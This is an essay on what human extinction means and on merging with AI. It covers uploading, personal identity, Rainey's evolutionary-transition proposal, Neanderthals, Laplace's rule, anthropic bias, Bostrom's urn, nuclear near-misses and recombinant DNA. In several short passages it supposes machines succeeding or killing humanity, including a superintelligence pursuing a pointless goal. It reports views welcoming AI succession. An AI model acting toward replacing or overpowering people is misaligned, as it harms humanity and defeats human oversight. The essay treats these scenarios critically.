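In the biological sense, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct once no living human remained, whatever other beings took over.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term "existential risk," set a different standard. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Uploaded people or machines could carry on Earth-originating intelligent life, so the end of the biological species would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe under this definition. But Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe if people survived for a million years under a tyranny they could never overthrow.

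Much depends on what "desirable" means. Bostrom imagines machines that replace biological intelligence but have no conscious experience. Their civilisation might be rich and capable, but he counts this as a catastrophe because nobody would be there to enjoy it.

The philosopher and historian Émile Torres distinguishes six kinds of extinction in the book *Human Extinction*:

- **Demographic extinction:** the human population falls to zero.
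- **Terminal extinction:** the population falls to zero and stays there for good.
- **Final extinction:** the species ends for good and leaves no successors.
- **Phyletic extinction:** the species changes into a different one, through evolution or technology.
- **Normative extinction:** humans have successors, but the successors lack something important, such as consciousness.
- **Premature extinction:** the species ends before it has achieved some important goal.

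One event can be several of these kinds of extinction at once. Demographic extinction might not be terminal if someone, or some machine, later recreated people from stored embryos. Phyletic extinction can happen without anyone dying early, since a lineage can change slowly until biologists would classify it as a new species.

Torres also separates going extinct from being extinct. Some people think extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example through violence or hunger. They would see nothing wrong with extinction if everyone freely chose to upload their minds and nobody suffered. Others think the absence of humans afterwards is a further loss. Much of the debate about digital successors is over whether they would make up for that loss.

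### Four outcomes

The table applies these definitions to four ways in which merging, or the failure to merge, could turn out.

| Outcome | Has *Homo sapiens* ended? | Is it final extinction? | Is it an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has an implant | No | No | Only if it ruins the long-term future, for instance by giving one group permanent control |
| Everyone is uploaded and no bodies remain | Yes | No, if uploads count as successors | No, if uploads are conscious and can have a good future |
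| A merged minority outlives everyone else | No if they keep human bodies, yes if they are uploads | No, if uploads count as successors | Not necessarily, even though billions have died |
| Machines alone remain | Yes | Depends on whether the machines count as successors | Depends on whether their future is worth having |

Implants are the easiest case because children do not inherit them. Two people with implants would have an ordinary human baby. However strange their mental lives became, a population of implant users would remain *Homo sapiens* unless they also changed their genes.

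Uploading does end the biological species, because an upload has no cells or genes. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) expects other differences too. Uploads would never age, and they could share memories so easily that they would merge into a "giant amorphous digital hive mind". These differences are much less certain, because an emulation of one person's brain could keep its memories to itself, and software stops running when nobody maintains the computers.

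The definitions conflict most over cases where only a merged minority survives. Suppose a disaster kills everyone except a few thousand people with implants, who then rebuild and flourish. *Homo sapiens* would still exist, and intelligent life would have kept its potential. Bostrom could still call the disaster one of the worst events in history, even though it wasn't existential. But a government that ranked dangers only by existential risk might do too little to prevent such a disaster.

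Torres thinks the technology industry's leaders have something like this in mind, with the rich uploading themselves and leaving everyone else behind. This is a guess about their motives, but the same thing could happen without anyone intending it.

If only machines remain, Bostrom's definition requires that their future be desirable, as well as that they be intelligent and come from Earth. A superintelligence that killed everyone and spent the rest of time on some pointless goal would not meet the first requirement. Torres would call this normative extinction if we count such a machine as a successor. People disagree about whether a successor must descend from us, remember us, share our values or simply come after us.

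### Whether each person would survive

A species can outlive all its current members, as ours does every century or so. If uploading preserves people, everyone could live on even after *Homo sapiens* had ended. So someone deciding whether to merge needs to know whether they personally would survive, as well as whether humanity would.

Philosophers often approach this question by imagining a gradual replacement of the brain. Surgeons replace one neuron with a tiny chip that receives and sends the same signals at the same moments, so the neighbouring neurons carry on as before. The surgeons then replace another neuron, and continue until the whole brain is silicon. The patient behaves normally throughout, but it is not obvious that the patient is still conscious at the end.

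John Searle described one way that gradually replacing a brain with silicon chips could go wrong. The patient slowly goes blind and wants to tell the doctors, but hears his own voice saying that he can see perfectly well.

David Chalmers, one of the two philosophers who argued that Otto's notebook was part of his mind, thinks this is very unlikely. His argument, in a 1995 paper called *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, runs roughly as follows:

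1. If the silicon brain is not conscious, consciousness must have vanished suddenly or faded along the way.
2. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none, which is hard to believe.
3. If it faded, someone halfway through would see a pale pink where they used to see bright red, yet still sincerely report bright red.
4. That person would be attentive and rational but completely wrong about their own experience.
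5. Since this too is hard to believe, consciousness probably stays the same.

In Chalmers's second thought experiment, surgeons build a silicon copy of part of a patient's visual system, leave the original in place, and fit a switch between them. If the copy produced an experience of blue where the original produced red, flipping the switch back and forth would make the patient's experience alternate between the two colours. But the patient could never notice, because both circuits have the same effects on the rest of the brain.

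Chalmers presents this as an argument from plausibility rather than a proof. People do make mistakes about their own experience, though seldom such large ones. The argument also covers only replacements that leave the brain working exactly as before. Musk and Kurzweil want merging to make people far more capable, so the new parts would have to work differently from the old ones.

The philosopher Susan Schneider considers the case Chalmers leaves open. In a passage quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), she assumes for the sake of argument that microchips could support consciousness. But after too many changes, she writes, "the person who remains may not even be you". People who enhance themselves may end their own lives without knowing it, and the person who wakes up afterwards would remember choosing the operation and feel fine.

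It is hard to say how much change is too much. Adults differ enormously from the five-year-olds they once were and remember little of that time, but we do not say that the five-year-olds died. In a later paper, Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of a brain each month. The person surely survives each month, so it seems they survive all hundred. But the same reasoning would show that a heap of sand is still a heap when only one grain is left, so gradual merging may be no safer than sudden merging, even if it feels safer.

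Kurzweil defines humans as the species that goes beyond its limitations. That may be enough to meet Joy's objection, but it doesn't meet Schneider's, because a being could be human by that definition and still be a different person from the one who merged with the machine.

### Copies and branches

Uploading raises a problem that implants do not, because software is easy to copy. Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts an emulation. Chalmers calls the man who gets up from the scanner BioDave and the emulation DigiDave. Both remember being Dave. They cannot both be Dave, because they would then be one person, and they are plainly two, since DigiDave could be switched off while BioDave went on living.

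Most people would say that BioDave is the original. If the scan destroys the brain, as present methods do, DigiDave is exactly the same as he would be if BioDave had survived, and it is not clear why BioDave's death should turn a copy into him. The question already matters to some people. According to Torres, Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains well enough for someone to upload them.

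The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought such puzzles arise because people care about the wrong thing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into the body of one of his identical brothers. Both people who wake up have his memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, we would say that Parfit had survived, since people can live with half a brain. Parfit argued that it would be odd to say he dies just because the other half survives too.

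Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection rather than identity. Someone in the future must have the right connections to us, such as our memories, intentions and character. Two people can have those connections to Parfit even though they cannot both be Parfit. On this view DigiDave gives Dave most of what he wants from survival, whether or not DigiDave strictly is Dave.

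Many people find this impossible to accept. If someone were going to torture either BioDave or DigiDave tomorrow, Dave would badly want to know which of them he was going to be. Parfit's view is also less reassuring about enhancement than about copying. The connections he describes come in degrees, and a radically enhanced person might keep very few of them. That person could gradually lose what matters in survival over the years without dying on any particular day.

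### Whether to welcome successors

Some people would be content for machines to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book and thought we should be as glad of their success as parents are of their children's. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems by reward), argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. Torres reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, sees digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

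People who welcome a machine future can argue that human life is valuable because people think, feel, love and discover things. If machines could do all of this, and do more of it for longer, it would be strange to insist that they be made of cells. We would not think less of a kind and intelligent alien because it was not human. Larry Page has reportedly accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist" for putting humans first.

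The comparison between machines and children is less convincing than it sounds. Parents die whether or not they have children, and children do not hasten their parents' deaths to take their place. Machines that replaced humanity would cut short lives that could have continued, or prevent the births of children people wanted. Human children also keep much of the way of life their parents valued.

Another objection is that humanity's end might be a loss however well its successors did, even if no one died early. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something a little better. Someone who loves a painting would mind if a museum swapped it for a slightly finer one, and humanity might be valuable in the same way. Bernard Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe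 would be better without us. He thought a person who sided with them would have misunderstood what ethics is for.

Torres distinguishes technologies that improve human life from those that replace it with something else. By this standard, pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease are acceptable, and uploading is not. These cases are clear, but a long series of small improvements could end up replacing human life without anybody noticing.

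The two camps do not match the usual division between people who fear AI and people who want to build it quickly. Torres reports that Yudkowsky, who warns that a superintelligence would kill everyone, has also described a happy future in which people live as digital beings. Unlike Torres, who objects to any replacement of humanity, Yudkowsky objects to bad successors.

Even someone who would welcome conscious successors has a reason to wait, because nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. If people handed over the world to machines that felt nothing, no conscious being would be left to notice the mistake. In Fortune's collection of views on AI, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft denies that AI systems feel anything, while Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind expects many researchers will soon consider them serious candidates for consciousness.

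### How a bacterium became part of us

The history of life includes mergers in which one partner survived but lost its independence. At least one and a half billion years ago, a free-living bacterium began living inside another microbe, an archaeon. Its descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in our cells.

The bacterium's free-living relatives typically have a few thousand genes. A human mitochondrion has 37, and only 13 of those code for proteins. Some of the missing genes disappeared because the host made them unnecessary, and many others moved into the host's DNA. The cell nucleus now holds the genes for more than a thousand proteins that mitochondria need, so a mitochondrion cannot live outside a cell. The number of mitochondria in a cell also depends on the cell's needs.

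A good deal of the bacterium survived. Mitochondria still have their own DNA and protein-making machinery, divide in two as bacteria do, and use oxygen to release energy from food. If success means having many descendants, the bacterium did extremely well, since almost every animal, plant and fungus depends on them. But organisms can lose their mitochondria. In 2016 biologists described a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, whose ancestors had lost theirs completely.

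Biologists call this kind of merger an evolutionary transition in individuality. Things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger individual, and natural selection begins to act on the whole.

### Rainey's proposal

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that people and AI could go through such a transition. Natural selection can act on pairs of people and AI devices only if the pairs differ, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring resemble their parents. People already meet these conditions, but AI devices do not have offspring, so the pairing needs some other way to pass from one generation to the next.

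Rainey's team showed in a laboratory that outsiders can impose this kind of inheritance. They mixed two strains of bacteria that differed only in colour, one red and one green, in 60 wells. An equal mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours the researchers kept the 30 communities closest to yellow and used samples from each to start two new ones. In a control group, they chose the 30 survivors at random. After 35 rounds the faster-growing green strain had taken over all the control communities, but selection had kept the others yellow.

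The researchers supplied everything that made the pairs reproduce, which Rainey calls a scaffold. He expects partners in such a system to evolve ways of staying together and eventually no longer need the scaffold. Mathematical models support this, though the experiment did not run long enough to show it.

For people, the scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to own an AI device and parents to copy what their devices had learned onto the devices they gave their children. Families already do a little of this when a child gets an old phone with a parent's apps on it. Rainey thinks it would probably work best if the algorithms came from only one parent. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, which prevents conflict between two sets of mitochondria in the same cell.

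He describes this as a possibility and does not recommend it. A government or religious group could use such a system to plant algorithms that steer people towards its own goals, generation after generation.

One objection is that people have always passed on tools, and nobody thinks we are merging with simple ones like hammers. Rainey replies that a hammer hardly responds to its owner, while an AI system learns from its user and changes what the user does next, so people and AI systems could come to depend on each other much faster.

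*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three routes. Today's large AI systems are on the first. They last for years and developers keep updating them, but they have no offspring, so they can influence human evolution without forming a new individual with us. On the second, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve, then form partnerships with people. The third is inheritance from parents, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate.

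He adds that businesses might start to reproduce. If an AI system contained a company's routines and knowledge, the owners could copy it to a new site, where it would recruit and train new staff. Competition would then favour the companies that copied themselves most faithfully, and people working under such a system would probably keep their jobs by following its instructions.

He uses the mitochondrion to warn that humans could end up in an "essential but subordinate role", even though they built the AI. Selection on a combined individual does not depend on which partner came first or made the other.

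### A less gloomy version, and a stricter test

Rainey and Michael Hochberg had made a similar comparison in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. They imagined a division of labour in which people provide reproduction, energy and bodies, while a decentralised AI system coordinates information. In their opening paragraphs, which Bownds (2025) reprints in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they suggest that people would design and deploy the AI at first, but that competition and economic pressure could also help such a system emerge.

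The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists AI's influence on people's partners, careers and access to education as early signs of the change. In it, Hochberg says the change would not necessarily be threatening, because in earlier transitions the parts also lost autonomy and the result was more complex and stable forms of life. That is some comfort if we care about the stability of the whole, but much less to people, who would be the parts. The two biologists do want people to steer the process and keep their agency, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

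People and AI could form a single individual in the evolutionary sense without sharing a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Edward Ruoyang Shi, 2026) adds a separate test for a single mind and distinguishes five levels of integration between people and AI.

| Level | What it involves | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | The user could drop the AI without changing how they think | Current tools |
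| Scaffolding | AI organises information, but the person sets the goals and judges the results | Common |
| Recurrent coupling | Person and AI regularly shape each other's next step | Emerging |
| Partial integration | Shared records make the future of both depend on their history together | Possible with AI agents |
| Full cognitive integration | Both maintain and revise a shared memory of events and use it in many kinds of thinking | Not established |

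The highest level requires far more than dependence. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, but the system is still outside the driver's mind. Shi would look for cases where a person's memories change the AI's records and those records change what the person later remembers, while the person can still correct errors. His proposal is therefore testable, at least in principle. By his standard, even Neuralink's user with an AI agent probably has only a tool or a close working partnership.

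### Where the comparison with mitochondria fails

The first difficulty with Rainey's proposal is speed. His 35 rounds of selection took 70 days. At about 27 years per generation, 35 human generations would take more than 900 years, and nothing like today's AI devices is likely to exist by then.

A standard formula from animal breeding shows a second problem:

R = h²S

Here S is how far the individuals that reproduce differ from the average in some trait, h² is the share of that difference that their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. If the most successful pairs are 10 points above average and h² is 0.4, the next generation's average rises by 4 points. But AI companies send the same updates to everyone. If a child's device soon works like every other child's, little of the parents' AI remains to inherit, and the AI's contribution to h² falls towards zero.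 Rainey's scheme would work only if the personal part of each AI system mattered a lot and survived every update.

Daniel McShea, a biologist, doubts that human societies are becoming higher-level individuals. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, lists his four reasons. People belong to many overlapping groups instead of one neat hierarchy. Societies compete mainly by lasting or growing, seldom by having offspring. People's roles differ mostly in behaviour, and people can reverse these differences. Parts of a larger individual usually become simpler, but humans show little sign of this.

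Nejad Kourki considers the lack of reproduction the most serious of these. Rainey agrees with him about societies, but Rainey's pairs of people and devices partly escape the objection because people have children. The objection applies more strongly to companies. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, also notes that it is unclear how humans and self-copying AI systems could begin such a transition.

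McShea's last two reasons also seem to apply to people and AI. Mitochondria lost genes that they can't regain by practising. The Turkish pupils who relied on a chatbot learned less mathematics, but they could still learn it later, and their children will be born with the same abilities as anyone else's. People can also repeal a law that makes them carry AI devices, at least while they still control their governments.

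The editors of the journal issue that carried Rainey's first paper put McShea's article last to emphasise how uncertain the subject is. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, call the subject "still largely speculative". Rainey has described a consistent way for people and AI to become one individual, but nobody has shown that it has begun. The mitochondrion is most useful as an example of how a lineage can survive a merger, and even multiply, after losing nearly all its independence.

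### What became of the Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer comparison in one respect, because they were people. They disappeared as a separate population about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread through Europe. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate and the Neanderthals' small numbers contributed. Some Neanderthals had children with modern humans, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa now get 1 to 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

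Measured by how much of their DNA exists, Neanderthals are thriving. About 6.7 billion people live outside Africa. If Neanderthal DNA makes up 1.5 per cent of their genomes on average, together they carry as much of it as 100 million Neanderthals would. Probably no more than tens of thousands of Neanderthals were alive at any one time. Some of this DNA still affects the body, including the immune system.

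Nobody today lives as the Neanderthals did, speaks their languages or identifies as one of them, so it would be strange to say that they survived as a people. In Torres's terms, they suffered terminal extinction but not final extinction, since they have descendants of a sort. Something similar could happen to humanity if a small merged population kept a few human traits while everything else about human life disappeared. Counting the surviving traits would then leave out most of what people had lost.

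The comparison fails because Neanderthals and modern humans were close enough relatives to have children together, who inherited half their DNA from each parent, while people and machines cannot. AI systems get mostly our writing from us, which preserves far more about our lives than the Neanderthals left of theirs. A machine might therefore be able to describe human history in great detail. But a child with one Neanderthal parent was plainly a conscious person with a life of its own, and nobody can yet say that of a machine.

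## What surviving earlier inventions does and does not show

For hundreds of thousands of years, Neanderthals survived every invention that they or their neighbours made. Then modern humans spread through Europe with better tools, which may well have contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. Until that point, a Neanderthal could have used an argument that people now use about AI:

1. We have survived every invention so far.
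2. The next invention is like the earlier ones in the ways that matter for survival.
3. We will therefore probably survive the next one.

This is an induction, an argument from observed cases to an unobserved one. The first step is true of our species as a whole, so the argument depends on the second step and on how much we can infer from a record of survival.

### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has always risen before. His rule also applies to inventions. If humanity has survived n inventions and none has been fatal, the chance that the next one is fatal is

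1 / (n + 2)

To derive the rule, let θ be the chance that any one invention is fatal. Laplace starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of surviving n inventions is (1 − θ)ⁿ, so a long record of survival makes the high values of θ less believable. The average value of θ, after giving each value a weight of (1 − θ)ⁿ, is

∫ θ(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ / ∫ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1 / (n + 2)

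where both integrals run from 0 to 1. By the same method, the chance that at least one of the next m inventions is fatal is m / (n + m + 1).

| What counts as a comparable case | n | Chance that the next one is fatal | Chance that at least one of the next ten is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every major invention | 100 | 1 in 102, about 1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Inventions that transformed whole societies, such as electrification | 10 | 1 in 12, about 8 per cent | 48 per cent |
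| Nuclear weapons only | 1 | 1 in 3, about 33 per cent | 83 per cent |

The answer depends almost entirely on the reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster chooses to count. A forecaster who sees AI as one more major invention can count a hundred cases, but one who compares it only with inventions on the scale of electrification can count ten. Vinge thought a superhuman inventor would have no precedent, which leaves no cases to count and makes the chance one half. That figure reflects no evidence, because it is the average of the values the rule assumes before counting any cases.

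Harling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, ran into the same difficulty when he used the rule to estimate the risk of extinction over the next hundred years. Counting each year since farming began as one trial gave a 1 per cent chance. Counting only the last 250 years, in which people made most of their technology, gave 28 per cent. Counting each year lived by each person since 1750 gave 62 per cent, and counting each billion dollars of economic output gave 90 per cent. The later methods give higher figures because the next century will probably contain far more people and output than the past did, so the past supplies few trials compared with the number to come. Harling warned readers not to take the model too literally.

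The rule makes several assumptions that are hard to defend for inventions:

- Every invention has the same chance of being fatal, however powerful it is.
- Surviving one invention does not affect the chance of surviving another.
- There is a natural way to count inventions.
- Before looking at the record, we should think it as likely that nearly all inventions are fatal as that hardly any are.

Changing the last assumption makes a large difference. In a comment on the post, Nuño Sempere wrote that he would give some probability to there being no fatal inventions. Suppose we start with even odds that no invention can be fatal, and otherwise reason as Laplace did. The chance that the next invention is fatal is then 1 / (n + 2)², which is about 0.01 per cent for n = 100, 0.7 per cent for n = 10 and 11 per cent for n = 1. Two people who agree on the record and the reference class could therefore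 still differ by a factor of about a hundred when n = 100.

Laplace's rule also leaves out most of what we know about each invention. It gives the bicycle the same weight as the hydrogen bomb. But nobody thinks the bicycle might have killed everyone, so surviving it is no evidence that we can survive something dangerous.

### Only survivors can look back

Anyone who checks whether humanity has survived will find that it has, because otherwise nobody would be there to check. We would see a record of survival whether the past had been safe or we had been extraordinarily lucky. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave no one to observe them.

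Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, studied how it might distort estimates of natural disasters. In their example, there is a 50 per cent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in a given million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Imagine a thousand planets like ours. Five hundred have no eruption, and 50 of the others survive theirs, which leaves 550 planets with people on them. Only 50 of those, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. In symbols, if P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving it, the share is

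PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09

Survivors who took this share as the true chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor is larger for deadlier disasters and grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events certain to kill everyone, we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that a species can treat its own long survival as evidence that fatal catastrophes are rare, even though it could not have observed its own extinction. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where eruptions on Earth cannot hurt her. Jill learns that people on Earth have survived for many generations. She can reasonably conclude that fatal eruptions are rare, since otherwise Earth would probably be empty by now. Jack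 knows the same history. The only other thing he knows is that he is Jack and not Jill, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so the record must be as good evidence for him as it is for her.

Past survival can be strong evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of a fatal disaster in each period is either 50 per cent or 1 per cent, and we have no idea which. A planet's chance of surviving ten periods is 1 in 1,024 at the higher risk and about 90 per cent at the lower. Our survival through ten periods would therefore favour the lower risk by more than 900 to 1. This holds even though survivors always see a clean record, because there would be far fewer survivors if the risk were high.

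The factor of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows that the chance of an eruption is one half and wants to guess how many eruptions the survivors will find. Geologists instead know how many eruptions there were and want to estimate the chance. Thomas compares this to tossing a coin to see whether it is fair, next to a dog that sometimes barks when the coin lands heads. If the dog doesn't bark, there were probably fewer heads than usual, but someone who has counted the heads can judge whether the coin is fair without considering the dog.

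Thomas acknowledges that his analysis relies on a disputed view of how to reason about being one observer among many. He still seems right that survival is evidence of low risk. But this gives the argument from past inventions only limited support, because it just lets us treat our survival of them as ordinary evidence, which is weak evidence about a new kind of technology.

Natural risks have a much longer record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. According to Thomas, surviving that long is a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is about 1 in 14,000. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. Even if they had added a 1 in 14,000 risk of extinction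 each year, humanity would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of surviving them until now, so our survival is almost no evidence against a risk of that size.

### An urn full of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) argues that luck played a large part in humanity's survival of its inventions so far. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without looking. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom writes that this is not because of careful policy: "We have just been lucky." People also cannot put a ball back, since they cannot un-invent anything.

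He adds that inventions made elsewhere have destroyed some societies, as European ships and weapons did in the Americas and Australia. We miss these losses if we only look at whether the species survived.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, because he would have had to explain the danger to persuade other physicists not to publish. Sooner or later any good science student could have worked out how to make a bomb, and somebody would have used one. Governments might then have banned glass and searched people's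 homes, and cities would have emptied.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is organised very differently. He says that at present governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation if they could, even at great cost to themselves. He counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention could cause extinction. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that nobody should be confident it is false.

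In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković, who also led the paper on volcanoes, doubts that the urn is a good model of real invention. He remarks that luck is notoriously hard to prove in science and that engineers do not draw inventions at random. They build on existing technologies through many steps of design and testing, and they can explain each step. He therefore thinks it should be possible to map which technologies lead to which others, find some of the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals and accepts that a complete map is a long way off.

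The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria is an example of what Ćirković has in mind, since biologists described the danger at least a decade before they expected anyone to be able to make the bacteria. But describing a danger in advance can also help people who are looking for a weapon, and it prevents harm only if everyone who could build the dangerous thing agrees not to.

Bostrom's own remedy is more controversial. He argues that civilisation would need real-time worldwide surveillance to protect itself against technologies that would let individuals kill millions. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* assumes that such technologies exist and still rejects this policy. A government that could watch everyone would also be very hard to remove, so a mistake about whom to trust with that power might be permanent.

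It is easier to judge whether we have been lucky by looking at particular inventions than by using the urn analogy. People worried at the time that two twentieth-century inventions might cause a worldwide disaster, and good records show what they did about it in both cases.

### Nuclear weapons

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this would not happen, and the project continued.

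Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. For the reaction to spread, hot air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacted very easily, and still found the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures far beyond the reach of the bombs then planned. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

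Their conclusion was correct, but they could have overlooked something, and no small experiment could have ruled that out completely. American weapon designers did make a serious mistake about fusion in 1954. They thought that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in a new hydrogen bomb, would add almost nothing to the explosion. The Castle Bravo test released about two and a half times as much energy as they expected, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. A similar mistake about nitrogen could have caused human extinction.

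The laws of physics made the atmosphere safe regardless of what the physicists decided, but survival in the crises that followed depended much more on individual people.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer also aboard, helped talk him out of it. Accounts differ on how close Savitsky came to firing, and the story became widely known only in 2002.

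On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from clouds, which the system registered as missile launches. Petrov could not have started a war alone. His superiors would have had to decide how to respond, but they would have had only minutes.

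These episodes help in estimating the risk of nuclear war, because the absence of one is weak evidence by itself. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 46 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been 93 per cent. The absence of nuclear war therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one. If two crises like these happened in 77 years and each had a one in ten chance of ending in war, they added an average risk of about 0.26 per cent a year. If the chance was one in three, they added about 0.9 per cent. Nobody knows the right figures, and there were other near-misses.

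The selection problem is also less serious for nuclear war than for extinction. RAND found no plausible way for nuclear war to kill everyone, so people would probably have survived to record one. But if RAND is right, surviving the nuclear age doesn't show that humanity can survive an invention capable of causing its extinction, so nuclear weapons, the most frightening case in the reference class, might not belong in it.

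Governments also deliberately restrained nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The number of warheads has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 to about 12,000. Nine countries have them today, whereas in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might by the 1970s. Most of this restraint came after the Cuban missile crisis, so the world went through the most dangerous period largely without it.

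Society only partly absorbed nuclear technology. Reactors became an ordinary, if unpopular, source of electricity. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but the world may have avoided nuclear war in 1962 and 1983 only because the right people happened to be on duty.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer genes from person to person, and Berg postponed the experiment.

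In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Nobody had been hurt, and the letter had no legal force. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most of the work could go on if the precautions matched the likely danger, but that the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. Other risky experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them, so that an accident would require both safeguards to fail.

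The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed rules in June 1976. The rules set four levels of laboratory security and banned some experiments, including deliberately releasing modified organisms. They applied only to NIH-funded research, though other countries adopted similar rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents examined whether the rules were strict enough.

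From the end of 1978, the NIH relaxed the rules in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt from the strictest requirements. Several findings supported this. When researchers fed volunteers the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it disappeared from their guts within days. Tests in mice showed that the DNA of a tumour virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than as part of the virus. Biologists had also discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a randomly chosen animal gene was less likely to work in them. Many laboratories had also done these experiments without known harm.

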